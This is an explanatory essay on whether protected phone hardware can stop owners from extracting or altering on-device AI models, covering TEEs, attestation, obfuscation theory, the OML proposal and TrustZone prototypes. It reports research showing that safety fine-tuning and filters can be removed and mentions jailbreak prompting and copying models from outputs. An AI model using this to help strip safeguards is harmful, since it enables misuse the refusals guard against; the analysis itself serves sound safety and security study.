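# Can hardware stop device owners from altering the AI models on their phones and embedded devices?

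## What it means to lock an AI model on a device someone else owns

An on-device AI model runs on a phone, a car or another machine in the user's possession, instead of on a server that the model's maker controls. This keeps the user's data on the device and lets the model work without a network connection. But the maker has much less control than a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, which can watch for misuse, fix the model overnight and cut off a customer. Makers train these models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, and some owners will want to remove both. The question is whether protected hardware inside the device can stop an owner from doing so when the owner lawfully holds the device and has unlimited time and physical access.

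Locking an AI model on a phone means protecting an ordinary file, small enough to copy or post online in minutes. The file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies access to the weights as the key to repurposing a model. Apple's 2025 technical report on the models behind its Apple Intelligence features describes a phone model with about three billion weights, compressed to 2 bits each. That comes to about 750 megabytes, roughly the size of a few hundred photos. The two phone versions of Google's openly published Gemma 4 are larger, at 1.3 and 2.5 gigabytes, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*.

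### From storage to the accelerator

The model file starts out in the phone's flash storage. Modern phones encrypt that storage, so an owner who unsolders the flash chip and reads it elsewhere gets unreadable data. But the operating system has to decrypt the file to use it, and whoever controls the operating system can read the decrypted file. Ordinary apps can't, because the operating system keeps them from reading its files or each other's. The owner therefore needs administrator control first, which some phones openly allow but others grant only if the owner gets around their security.

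To run the model, the phone copies weights from flash into working memory (DRAM). Conventional language models need all their weights in memory at once, as Apple explained in June 2026 when it announced a 20-billion-weight model that doesn't. The full model stays in flash, and the device loads only the parts that a given prompt needs. In both cases, the weights in use are normally unencrypted in memory so that the chip can calculate with them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can read all ordinary memory. If an app maker encrypts the model file separately, that protects the file in storage, but the kernel can still read the decrypted weights in memory.

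The accelerator, the part of the chip built for neural network multiplications, then fetches the weights from memory at addresses that a driver supplies. The driver is usually part of the operating system, so an owner who controls the operating system could point the accelerator at different weights.

Filters are separate programs that screen the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) traces the whole route a request takes on a Mac running Apple's 20-billion-weight model. The model was stored in a 4.95-gigabyte file in flash, and about 636 megabytes of weights stayed loaded for the accelerator. A separate process held two safety models of 300 million weights each, which, judging by their names, screen the request. Simon observed the system from outside, with the Mac's system protection on, and did not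 open any model files. The trace is good evidence of where the parts are, but it does not show how hard it would be for an owner to get at them.

### Why readable weights mean removable refusals

Filters are the easier of the two things an owner must remove to get a less restricted model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. If the phone skips the call to the filter, the model works just as before.

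A device's owner can remove safety tuning, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. There is no separate component to delete, because the results of this training are mixed into the model's weights with everything else it has learned. But the owner can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add or remove behaviour, including refusals, and takes a tiny fraction of the effort of building a model.

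In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive tampering. They applied nine tampering methods to each of 21 open-weight models (models whose makers publish the weights), searching through 40 settings for each combination of model and method. The models had up to eight billion weights, a range that includes phone-sized ones. The researchers counted only results where the score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 10 percent, to exclude models that tampering had simply broken. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher marks for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five variants that other researchers had hardened with defences meant to make safety training more durable.

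The 0.74 is a grade, not the share of requests answered, and it reflects the best of many attempts by a determined attacker. That seems the right case for an owner with unlimited time.

Current tamper-resistant training can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work laborious. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. A table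 that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025 lists no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the open releases it covers, which include models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

A better approach, which needs no special hardware, is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out whole fields of science can make safeguards more durable, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

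The discussion so far concerns weights that anyone can read. A maker who wants a model's refusals to last on someone else's phone has a strong reason to keep the weights unreadable on every phone, because an owner who extracts them from one device can publish them, and the maker cannot recall them.

### Secrecy, integrity and approval

Locking a model can mean any of three things. Secrecy of the weights means the owner can use the model but cannot read or copy its weights. Integrity means the device runs the model and its filters only in the form the maker approved. An approval check is broader and stops the device from running any model that is not on an approved list, whoever made it.

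A phone can easily achieve one of these aims without the others. It could verify a published model before every use, which would guarantee the model's integrity even though anyone can download the weights. Or it could hide the weights of its built-in assistant but still let the owner install an app containing another company's model, retrained to remove its refusals. The table shows what each aim would accomplish if the hardware worked perfectly.

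| What the owner does | Secrecy of the weights | Integrity of the model | Approval check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a PC and fine-tunes them there | Stops it | No effect | No effect, unless the PC has the check too |
| Puts fine-tuned weights back on the phone in place of the originals | Stops it, since the owner has no readable original to fine-tune | Stops it | Stops it |
| Switches off a filter on the phone | No effect | Stops it, if the check covers the filter | No effect, unless the list covers filters |
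| Installs a different model that has no refusals | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Words a request so that the unaltered model complies | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A maker protecting its own model needs both secrecy and integrity, because an owner blocked by one may get around it by exploiting a gap in the other. Neither does much for a government worried about harmful models in general, because open models small enough for a phone are free to download. Only an approval check would restrict those models, and only on devices that have one. An approval check is also by far the most intrusive of the three, since it limits what owners may run on their own devices even if they never use or alter the maker's model.

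The last row shows a limit of any device that guards against alteration. Clever prompting ("jailbreaking") leaves every weight and filter exactly as the maker approved it, so the device has no alteration to detect.

### The hardware, starting from a key in the chip

Phone makers already have a stack of protections that could serve these aims, and each layer leans on the one below.

Locking a model to a device depends on a key inside the main processor. The iPhone Wiki's *UID key* describes the iPhone's key as a 256-bit number, unique to each phone, that the factory fuses into the chip (newer chips generate their own). The phone encrypts its storage with this key, so its flash chips are unreadable in another iPhone. The chip's encryption circuits can use the key, but software has no instruction for reading it. Apple's chips also have a key common to every processor in a class, according to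 a glossary from Apple. A shared key would let a model's distributor send the same encrypted file to every phone of a generation, but one owner who extracted the key could decrypt the file for all of them. With individual keys, the distributor has to prepare the file separately for each phone or let each phone encrypt its own copy on arrival.

The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs when it powers up. The manufacturer fixes it in the silicon, so nobody can rewrite it later, and even the manufacturer cannot patch a flaw in it.

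The phone then performs a secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each program checks the maker's signature on the next before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the steps. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then checks the kernel. If either check fails, start-up stops and the user has to connect the device to a computer and restore it. Secure boot establishes that the phone started with the maker's operating system. It doesn't protect a model file that arrives later, in an app or a download, unless the operating system also checks that file.

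Even a genuine operating system may have security flaws, so chip designers added the trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. Even an administrator cannot read or change what runs there. Most phones have TrustZone, a TEE technology from the chip designer Arm. It divides the chip into a normal world, which runs the main operating system and apps, and a secure world with a small system of its own. The same processor cores switch between the two, and the hardware blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. A newer alternative is the protected virtual machine. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, sets aside memory for one virtual machine and hides it from everything else, including the operating system that requested it. Protected virtual machines have more room and can run fairly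 ordinary software, but they require trusting the hypervisor.

Apple's Secure Enclave takes a third form, a separate coprocessor with its own signed software. It dates from 2013, and MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) already describes the main ideas. The enclave keeps working even if an attacker has taken over the kernel, and it encrypts its part of memory with a temporary key derived from the key in the chip. Designers meant such spaces for small items such as passwords and fingerprint data. A language model needs hundreds of megabytes and, to run at a tolerable speed, access to the accelerator.

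Attestation lets a device prove its state to a remote server. The server sends a fresh random number. The device's hardware combines it with a fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the result with a key that only genuine chips hold, and sends it back. A model maker could use this to release a decryption key only to phones in an approved state. But attestation constrains the owner only while the server can withhold something the device needs. Once the phone has the key and the model, the owner can avoid further checks by keeping it offline.

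An owner could still reinstall an old version of the software and exploit a known security hole, because its signature stays valid after someone finds the hole. Makers guard against this in two main ways. The chip can keep a version counter that only goes up and refuse any version below it, or the maker's server can sign each installation for one chip and stop signing old versions. Apple ties software to individual devices with a 64-bit number unique to each processor, which it does not treat as secret. Models have the same problem if an earlier version refused fewer requests or had weaker filters.

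### Why an owner is harder to stop than a thief

These protections have worked well for their intended purpose, which was mostly to defend the device's owner. Apple says its encryption protects user data on lost and stolen devices, and from any "unauthorized person or process" that tries to use or change it. That phrase refers to thieves and malware.

A thief has the phone but not the passcode, and usually wants to get the owner's data before the owner can erase the phone remotely. A malware author may know a lot about the software but cannot open the case. The owner has the passcode, which unlocks whatever the phone encrypted on the owner's behalf. Owners can also take the phone apart, probe its circuits or interfere with its power supply. If they ruin it, they can buy an identical phone and continue, because it holds the same model weights.

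Defending a chip against that kind of attention costs money. It may take encrypted memory, sensors that notice tampering and circuits that check their own results, on every unit sold. TrustZone on its own separates programs by access rules and does not encrypt the secure world's memory, a sensible economy if the enemy is a malicious app and a doubtful one if the enemy has a workbench. For most uses phone makers had little reason to pay for more. Someone who breaks into their own phone to steal their own fingerprint data has gained nothing. (Paid films are the big exception, and there the makers did have to treat the customer as the adversary.)

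The owner also decides when to update. When a flaw exposes phones to thieves or malware, the maker can count on most customers wanting the fix. But an owner who wants the model's weights can keep the phone offline and unpatched until someone publishes a way to exploit the flaw.

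## What theory says about secrets kept on the owner's device

The standard objection to digital rights management (DRM), technology that lets a customer use a work only in the ways its seller permits, is that it gives the customer both the encrypted work and the key. Ordinary encryption protects a message from an eavesdropper who has the encrypted message but not the key. With DRM, the recipient is also the eavesdropper. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the customer has the encrypted film, the key and the machine that combines them. A stronger cipher doesn't help, because the customer can look for the key in the player instead of breaking the cipher.

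The same goes for an encrypted model. The phone must be able to decrypt the weights, so without protected hardware, an owner who controls the operating system can look for the key or copy the decrypted weights from memory.

A TEE keeps the key out of the operating system's reach, along with the decrypted weights if the whole model runs inside it. The owner still has everything needed to unlock the file but can't simply read the key, so the objection no longer shows that the owner will succeed. Whether the maker's secret stays safe depends on how much effort and money it takes to extract the key from the chip, or to trick the software that is allowed to use it.

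Models also have an advantage over films because their weights can stay protected while the owner uses the answers, whereas a film has to be shown, and a camera can record the screen. In this respect a model is more like a computer program. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues judged that tying a program to one machine was easier than protecting music or films, because a program needs only resistance to tampering, while content also needs somewhere to hide secrets. For an AI model, protecting integrity is likewise easier than keeping the weights secret. Even so, they reported that attackers had broken every copy protection system deployed for software.

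### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to disks passed between friends. They assumed that some users of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those users. So a lock on a popular work can stop almost everyone and still fail, because everyone else can get the work from the one person who broke it. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summed this up as "break once, infringe anywhere" and noted that independent security experts had agreed on it for years.

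The argument explicitly leaves out military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. A model on its maker's servers is such a secret, but it becomes a widely distributed work once the maker ships it on millions of phones. The assumption about interest fits AI models least well, since a leaked phone model is worth copying only if it offers something that free models don't.

A made-up example shows how hard it is to keep the weights secret. Suppose 1,000 people can attack the phone and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of extracting the weights. The chance that all of them fail in a given year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 63 percent within one year and 95 percent within three. To bring the yearly risk down to 5 percent, the maker would have to cut each attacker's chance to about 1 in 19,500.

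The calculation assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently, which they don't. If they share what they learn, each one's chance of success rises. But they all face the same chip, and if it has no flaw that any of them could find, all 1,000 will fail. If there is a 50 percent chance that the chip is that good, the risk of a leak can't exceed 50 percent, however many people try. The 63 percent figure is therefore not a forecast, but it illustrates that a lock that defeats 999 out of 1,000 capable attackers may still not keep a secret.

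Giving every phone its own key doesn't change this. The files on the other phones contain the same weights, so nobody needs to decrypt them.

Integrity is different because, with the same numbers, one attacker on average gets a phone to run an altered model, while the other 999 phones still run the approved one. Each owner has to defeat the check on their own device, unless somebody can package a method for others to use. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if a break on one device works on all devices of its class ("break once, break everywhere"), and strong if the knowledge gained from one device doesn't help to break another. The protection on DVDs was weak, and the program that defeated it spread on websites and even T-shirts.

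An attack that exploits a flaw in the phone's software is easy to share, since other owners only have to download a tool and run it. An attack that requires opening the phone and disturbing its circuits is much harder to share, so integrity might survive it on nearly all phones. But a single success in a laboratory would end secrecy, because it yields a file that anyone can download.

### Hiding weights in scrambled code

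A maker might hope to avoid depending on hardware by obfuscating the program, or scrambling it so thoroughly that the owner can run it but not understand it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, defines this precisely. An obfuscator turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is a "virtual black box", which means that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also efficiently work out by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. An owner could study the whole file of a language model protected this way and learn no more than by chatting with it.

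Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can stop every program's code from revealing more than its answers do. They constructed a family of programs whose original source code can be quickly reconstructed from any working version, however scrambled, even though the programs' answers reveal practically nothing about it. Roughly speaking, each program outputs its secret when its input is a working copy of itself, which only someone who holds the code can supply.

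The proof also covers obfuscators that only approximately preserve a program's function. Under widely believed assumptions, it extends to shallow circuits of threshold gates, which add up their inputs and switch on when the sum passes a cutoff, much like the units of a simple neural network. But the counterexamples are, in the authors' words, "somewhat contrived", and the theorem doesn't show that a language model is one of them. It rules out a method that works for all programs and leaves open whether some method works for a useful class of them.

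It also doesn't rule out weaker goals, the most important of which is indistinguishability obfuscation. This means that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. It doesn't guarantee that any particular secret, such as a set of weights, stays hidden. It also isn't practical. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* reports that Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that recent work makes it achievable under reasonable assumptions, but that with cautious settings the programs would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

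These limits don't apply to a working TEE, because the theorem assumes an owner who can read the whole program. The chip physically protects secrets that software can't protect in general, so their secrecy depends entirely on the chip. If it leaks, the maker can still scramble the code it was protecting, but has no proof of how long the scrambling will keep the secrets hidden.

### A proposal for models that need permission

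*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) tried to define what a lock on a freely distributed model would have to achieve. The initials stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. People can run the model on their own machines, but the maker gets paid for each use and can refuse permission. The work began as the white paper of Sentient, a startup that combines cryptocurrency and AI, according to a slide deck of the same title (Cheng, 2025).

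Before the model answers a request x, the user's device computes a short code h(x) from the request and sends it to the maker. If the maker agrees, it uses a secret key to compute a permission token for that request and sends the token back. The locked model takes both the request and the token. With a valid token, its answer must differ from the original model's by at most a small amount, ε_utility. With an invalid token, the answer must differ by more than a larger amount, ε_robust. A third number, ε_overhead, limits the extra computation.

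Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change every part of the distributed model and obtain a certain number of permitted answers. The attacker wins by building a standalone model that answers new requests about as well as the original, or by forging a token that works for a new request.

This definition is useful, but it doesn't fit the problem of removable refusals well. The phone would have to contact the maker for every request, so the model couldn't be used offline. And if h(x) conceals the request, as it must to protect the user's privacy, the maker can't tell from it whether the request is harmful.

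If such a lock only checks for a valid token before running the model, an attacker who can edit the program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check so deeply with the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They compare several constructions.

| Construction | How it works | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Weaves the check into the model's calculations and disguises it | Negligible | Skilled engineers can eventually remove the check |
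| TEE | Decrypts and runs the model in protected hardware after checking the token | Moderate | Everything depends on the chip vendor |
| Homomorphic encryption | Calculates on encrypted weights, so that only the maker can decrypt the answer | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Far too slow for large language models |
| Hybrid | Protects a small core with hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of the core | Inherits the weaknesses of its parts |
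| Fingerprinting | Trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model so that the maker can recognise it | Close to none | Detects misuse only afterwards |

They also prove that no construction can be perfect. An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers can reconstruct what the model does from the answers alone. If the number of possible requests is finite, the attacker can ask them all and store the answers in a table. They conclude that "absolute guarantees are unattainable", so a lock has to rely on computational difficulty and economics.

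A more positive theorem states that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build the lock, if it were available for AI models. The proof seems to establish less than this, because it relies on an equivalent version of the program in which nobody can separate the check from the model, and indistinguishability alone doesn't guarantee that such a version exists.

OML 1.0, the construction they built, uses fingerprinting to catch misuse afterward rather than prevent it. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Testers then send the secret questions to public services, and a service that gives the secret answer without a matching record loses its deposit. A company that leaves a share α of its queries unreported passes n tests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so one that hides a tenth of its queries has about a 0.5 percent chance of passing 50 tests.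 This may well deter a business. But Cheng concedes that the method can't detect private use or take back access once someone has the model. A phone owner who alters a model at home would therefore go undetected.

### What a perfect lock leaves open

Even if the hardware always stopped owners from extracting the weights or altering a filter, an owner who wants answers that the model refuses to give could still run another model, find a wording that gets past the refusals, or train a copy on the locked model's outputs.

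The easiest option is to run another model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model scored significantly higher on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was six months when they required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

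The lag may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and laboratories don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

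All of these figures concern frontier models, most of which are far too large for a phone. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year, though such a card is still much more powerful than a phone. But the locked phone model isn't at the frontier either. Its competitors are free models of similar size, such as Gemma 4, and the tampering experiments by Hossain and colleagues covered models in that range. For general conversation, the owner may lose little by switching to a free model, and an approval check is the only improvement to the lock that would change that.

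Substitution works less well for specialised models, so a lock on one protects something the owner can't get elsewhere. A car's driving model can't easily be replaced with a free one, because the replacement would have to fit that car's sensors and controls. A phone's built-in assistant may have access to messages and apps that a downloaded model lacks.

The owner doesn't need a second model to prompt the locked one. Secrecy makes prompting harder, because an owner who can't read the weights can't use them to calculate which wording will work and has to find it by trial and error. But nobody monitors an offline phone the way a chatbot company monitors its servers. The owner can automate the attempts, run them for months and decline any update that would block a prompt that works. Such a prompt is also easy to share, because it is only text and is likely to get much the same response from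 every phone with the same model and filters.

Copying the model from its outputs takes the most work. The blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) raises the question of what it could mean to hide a program that people can learn completely by trying inputs and looking at the results. Barak and colleagues constructed programs at the opposite extreme, whose answers reveal almost nothing about them. A language model is much closer to the learnable extreme, because its makers trained it on examples and someone else can train another model on its answers.

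Cheng and colleagues put a number on this. An attacker who collects N permitted answers can, with probability 1 − δ, produce a copy with an average squared error of at most ε if

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the family of models that the attacker searches and C is a constant. To halve the error, the attacker needs four times as many answers. They infer that a maker has to limit how many answers any one user gets. The formula gives no usable limit for a language model, though, because d is enormous and the theorem assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting model in the family. It also doesn't show that staying below the limit is safe. An attacker who starts from a good open model has much less to learn.

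A server can count a user's requests and cut the user off after too many. A phone that works offline can enforce such a limit only if protected hardware keeps the count, and the limit would also restrict honest owners who use their phones a lot. At 30 tokens (word fragments) a second, one phone produces about 2.6 million tokens in a day of continuous use.

A copy will learn the original's refusals if the copier includes them in the training data. If the copier leaves them out, the copy may be more compliant, but it can't learn dangerous details that the original never gave. For a phone-sized model, copying therefore seems worth the trouble mainly when the original does something that free models can't.

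### Delay, revocation and owners who never try

Defenders of locks can reply that a lock doesn't have to last forever. Biddle and colleagues granted that DRM systems of their time typically lasted months to years, but added that those systems mostly protected material that drew little interest and was also available unprotected. For films and games, at least, sellers can measure the value of a delay in sales.

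Delaying a leak should be worth more for an AI model than for a film, because models go out of date quickly. If free models catch up within a year, a lock that holds for a year has protected the weights for most of their commercial life. But this mainly benefits the maker. The faster free models catch up, the less the lock limits what owners can do. A harmful capability also remains harmful after a better model comes out, so a leak after a year can still enable misuse.

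Makers can also revoke keys. Satellite television companies change their broadcast keys every few seconds, which limits the use of a stolen key. This works because customers keep needing the next broadcast. A model maker can refuse to send its next model to phones with a known flaw, but it can't revoke a file that people already have. And if the flaw is in the boot ROM, which nobody can patch, the maker has to choose between denying the next model to every honest owner of that phone and sending it to phones that attackers can break into.

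Revocation would be more precise if the maker could tell which phone the weights leaked from. The maker could give each phone a slightly different version of the weights, so that a published copy could be traced to its source. Biddle and colleagues discuss the same idea for films and music, and point out that someone with several copies can average them to damage the mark. With AI models, an attacker can average the weights. Cheng and colleagues cite early tests in which one kind of fingerprint survived this whenever the merged model remained useful, while another kind of mark did not. Making millions of different versions would also be expensive, and the published copy would still be available after the phone was identified.

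Finally, most owners will never try to remove a model's refusals, which matters a great deal for integrity. If altering the model takes hours of work and risks ruining the phone, nearly all phones will keep running the approved version, even if the lock is mediocre. This helps secrecy much less. If the maker sells 100 million phones, only 0.001 percent of owners need to try for there to be the 1,000 attackers in the calculation above.

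Even if most owners never try to extract the secret, it stays protected only if the few who succeed can't easily share the model file. Biddle and colleagues accept that even weak DRM works well when people share only within small, isolated groups. But people already publish models with their safeguards removed on public websites, where an owner who would never attack a chip can download one in minutes.

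## Experiments that run the whole model inside protected hardware

The most direct way to keep a model's weights from the device's owner is to decrypt and run the model entirely inside the TEE. Decrypted weights then never enter memory that the operating system can read. Most phones could attempt this with TrustZone, although language models are hard to run there for several reasons.

### Why a language model fits badly into TrustZone

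TrustZone's secure world typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, according to Moon, Kim and colleagues in *ASGARD*. A model with eight billion weights at 8 bits each takes about 8 gigabytes. A phone maker could permanently reserve that much for the secure world, but this would leave less memory for every other program. When Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, reserved 8 of a test board's 16 gigabytes, a database program on the board processed 43 percent fewer transactions per second.

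The alternative is to borrow memory when a request arrives and return it afterwards. TrustZone makes this slow because it can protect only a few regions (typically eight), and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. On a phone that has been running for a while, the free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data. Wu and colleagues found that obtaining 8 gigabytes this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary scattered memory.

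The weights also have to stay encrypted in storage because the normal operating system runs the file system, so the TEE has to decrypt them every time it loads the model.

The accelerator is the other obstacle, since its driver is part of the normal operating system. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TZ-LLM* that the driver on their test chip and the parts of Linux it depends on total more than 60,000 lines of code. Moving all of that into the secure world would greatly increase the amount of code that has to be free of exploitable flaws. But running the model without the accelerator is much slower. In Wu and colleagues' test, the calculations for a 128-token prompt took 30.06 seconds on the processor alone and 1.94 seconds with the accelerator.

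Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists two ways to bring an accelerator into a TEE. Chip designers can build protection into the accelerator itself, or engineers can connect a protected processor to an ordinary accelerator. The phone prototypes that use an accelerator rely on the second method because they have to work with existing chips.

### TZ-LLM, step by step

Wang and colleagues tested their design on an Arm development board with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their running example is Llama-3-8B, an openly published model from Meta, at 8 bits per weight. When a user sends a 512-token prompt and the TEE has to start from nothing, start-up takes 11.6 seconds. Initialising the program takes 2.3 seconds, obtaining 8 gigabytes of unbroken memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. That leaves about 4.2 seconds for reading the model file from flash, which fits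 the board's reading speed of about 2 gigabytes a second. The processor then needs another 164 seconds to work through the prompt without the accelerator, so the user waits almost three minutes for the first word.

To shorten the start-up, TZ-LLM uses a technique called pipelined restoration. A language model calculates in layers, always in the same order, and each layer uses only its own weights. The TEE therefore doesn't need the whole model before it begins. While the accelerator works on the first layer, the processor can decrypt the second and the flash can deliver the third. The wait for the first token is then no longer the sum of all the steps. At best, it is as long as the busiest part of the system needs:

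wait ≥ max(reading, processor work, calculation)

Processor work here means moving memory, decrypting, and doing the processor's share of the model's calculations. Calculation means the processor's and accelerator's shares of those calculations together. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the measured waits came within about 10 percent of this limit.

The processor is often the bottleneck, because three kinds of work compete for it. TZ-LLM runs any calculation that is ready, and otherwise prepares the layer that the model will need soonest. It splits the preparation into small pieces so that a calculation never waits long behind it. After the model answers, TZ-LLM keeps the earliest layers in protected memory if the phone has memory to spare, and releases the rest starting from the last layer. Releasing memory in this order keeps the protected region in one continuous block, and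 keeping the earliest layers lets the next request start at once. Loading a saved snapshot of the initialised program avoids the 2.3 seconds of initialisation.

The normal operating system still reads the file, but it handles only encrypted data. It copies the data into memory that the TEE has not yet protected. The TEE then extends its protected region over that memory, verifies a checksum and decrypts the weights with a key that only the secure world's operating system can unlock.

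Wang and colleagues split the accelerator's driver in two. The larger part stays in the normal world, where it manages power and schedules jobs. The smaller part, about 1,000 lines, runs in the secure world and only launches protected jobs. For each job, it puts an empty placeholder in the normal queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the small driver blocks the normal world from the accelerator's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the accelerator reach the protected memory. It also checks that the job is next in order, because a hostile operating system could try to repeat or reorder jobs.

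The researchers ran four models on three sets of realistic requests. TZ-LLM reached the first token 76.1 to 90.9 percent sooner than a simple TEE version without these improvements. It took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to reach the first token than an unprotected version that also loads the model from flash for every request, and it generated the rest of the answer 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly.

Those ranges obscure a weakness at medium prompt lengths. In separate tests with 128-token prompts, the extra wait for the first token reached 55.3 percent. Reading the file takes most of the time with very short prompts, and calculation does with long ones. In both cases, TZ-LLM can do much of the moving and decrypting in otherwise idle time. At medium lengths, the combined work keeps the processor too busy for that.

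An unprotected model that is already in memory is much harder to match. Wang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM's overhead against one is 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat prompts, but only 8.1 to 21.2 percent on the two sets with longer prompts. They consider the comparison impractical because a loaded model takes up so much memory. That's fair for an 8-gigabyte model, but the Mac that Simon traced kept 636 megabytes of weights loaded, so at least one maker is willing to use a smaller amount of memory this way. TZ-LLM could also keep its weights loaded, in protected memory.

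Phone makers often ship models that are smaller than Llama-3-8B and so load faster. At the test board's speed, Apple's 750-megabyte phone model would take less than half a second to read. But TZ-LLM loads every part of a model, so Apple's 20-billion-weight model would lose its main advantage, which is loading only the parts a prompt needs.

### Hiding memory page by page

Much of TZ-LLM's complexity comes from the need for unbroken memory. A hypervisor avoids that need because it can hide scattered pages of a few kilobytes each. FlexServe, from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, still runs the model in TrustZone's secure world but uses a small hypervisor to hide the weights' memory from the normal operating system. Obtaining 8 gigabytes of memory this way took 0.57 seconds. On average, the first token arrived 2.44 times as fast as with a TrustZone design similar to TZ-LLM,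 which had pipelining and used the accelerator. Decoding was 0.57 to 6.29 percent slower than without protection.

Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach, partly because the hypervisor's extra bookkeeping slows down other apps even while the model is idle. In their tests, the slowdown averaged 2.0 percent and reached 9.8 percent. FlexServe switches the bookkeeping off when nobody is using the protected model. Switching it on again takes about 3 milliseconds, including a check that nobody has altered the hypervisor in the meantime. The objection still partly applies, because the phone must clear the weights from memory before it drops the protection, and then has to load them again.

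ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues presented in 2025, runs the model in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. It extends protected KVM, a hypervisor already available in Android's version of Linux. The virtual machine runs a stripped-down Linux, so the accelerator manufacturer's driver works there without changes. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct access to the accelerator but keeps sole control of the circuits that determine which devices can reach which memory. It assigns the accelerator to only one virtual machine at a time and resets it whenever it reassigns it, so that no weights remain there.

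The virtual machine starts only on a genuine platform, from an image that the model's maker has signed, and on a phone whose start-up software is still locked. It receives the model only after proving its identity to the maker's server by attestation. An owner who unlocks the phone to install another operating system therefore loses the model.

ASGARD took 2.01 percent longer than an unprotected version to run MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network. Most of its overhead comes from interruptions. When the accelerator reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the processor, which has to leave the virtual machine to handle the interruption and then return. ASGARD groups these operations to reduce the number of exits. For the text-generating part of Lite Transformer, a small language network, grouping cut the exits from 38 to 20 and the overhead from 33.88 to 3.26 percent.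 Across all six networks tested, the final overhead was at most 6.07 percent, and one network ran slightly faster than its unprotected version.

ASGARD also added a modest amount of trusted code, with about 2,000 lines added to a 12,000-line hypervisor to control the accelerator's access to memory and about 200 more to hand the accelerator over. But the secrecy of the weights also depends on the software inside the virtual machine, including its Linux kernel and the accelerator's driver. The virtual machine's image is 17.4 megabytes, even after the researchers disabled 471 of the kernel's 915 configuration options.

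ASGARD's low overhead may not carry over to a chatbot on a phone. Moon and colleagues gave each virtual machine 512 megabytes of memory and fed the text networks 16 tokens at a time. They did not have to find gigabytes of memory on a busy phone, the problem that most of the new techniques in TZ-LLM and FlexServe were designed to solve.

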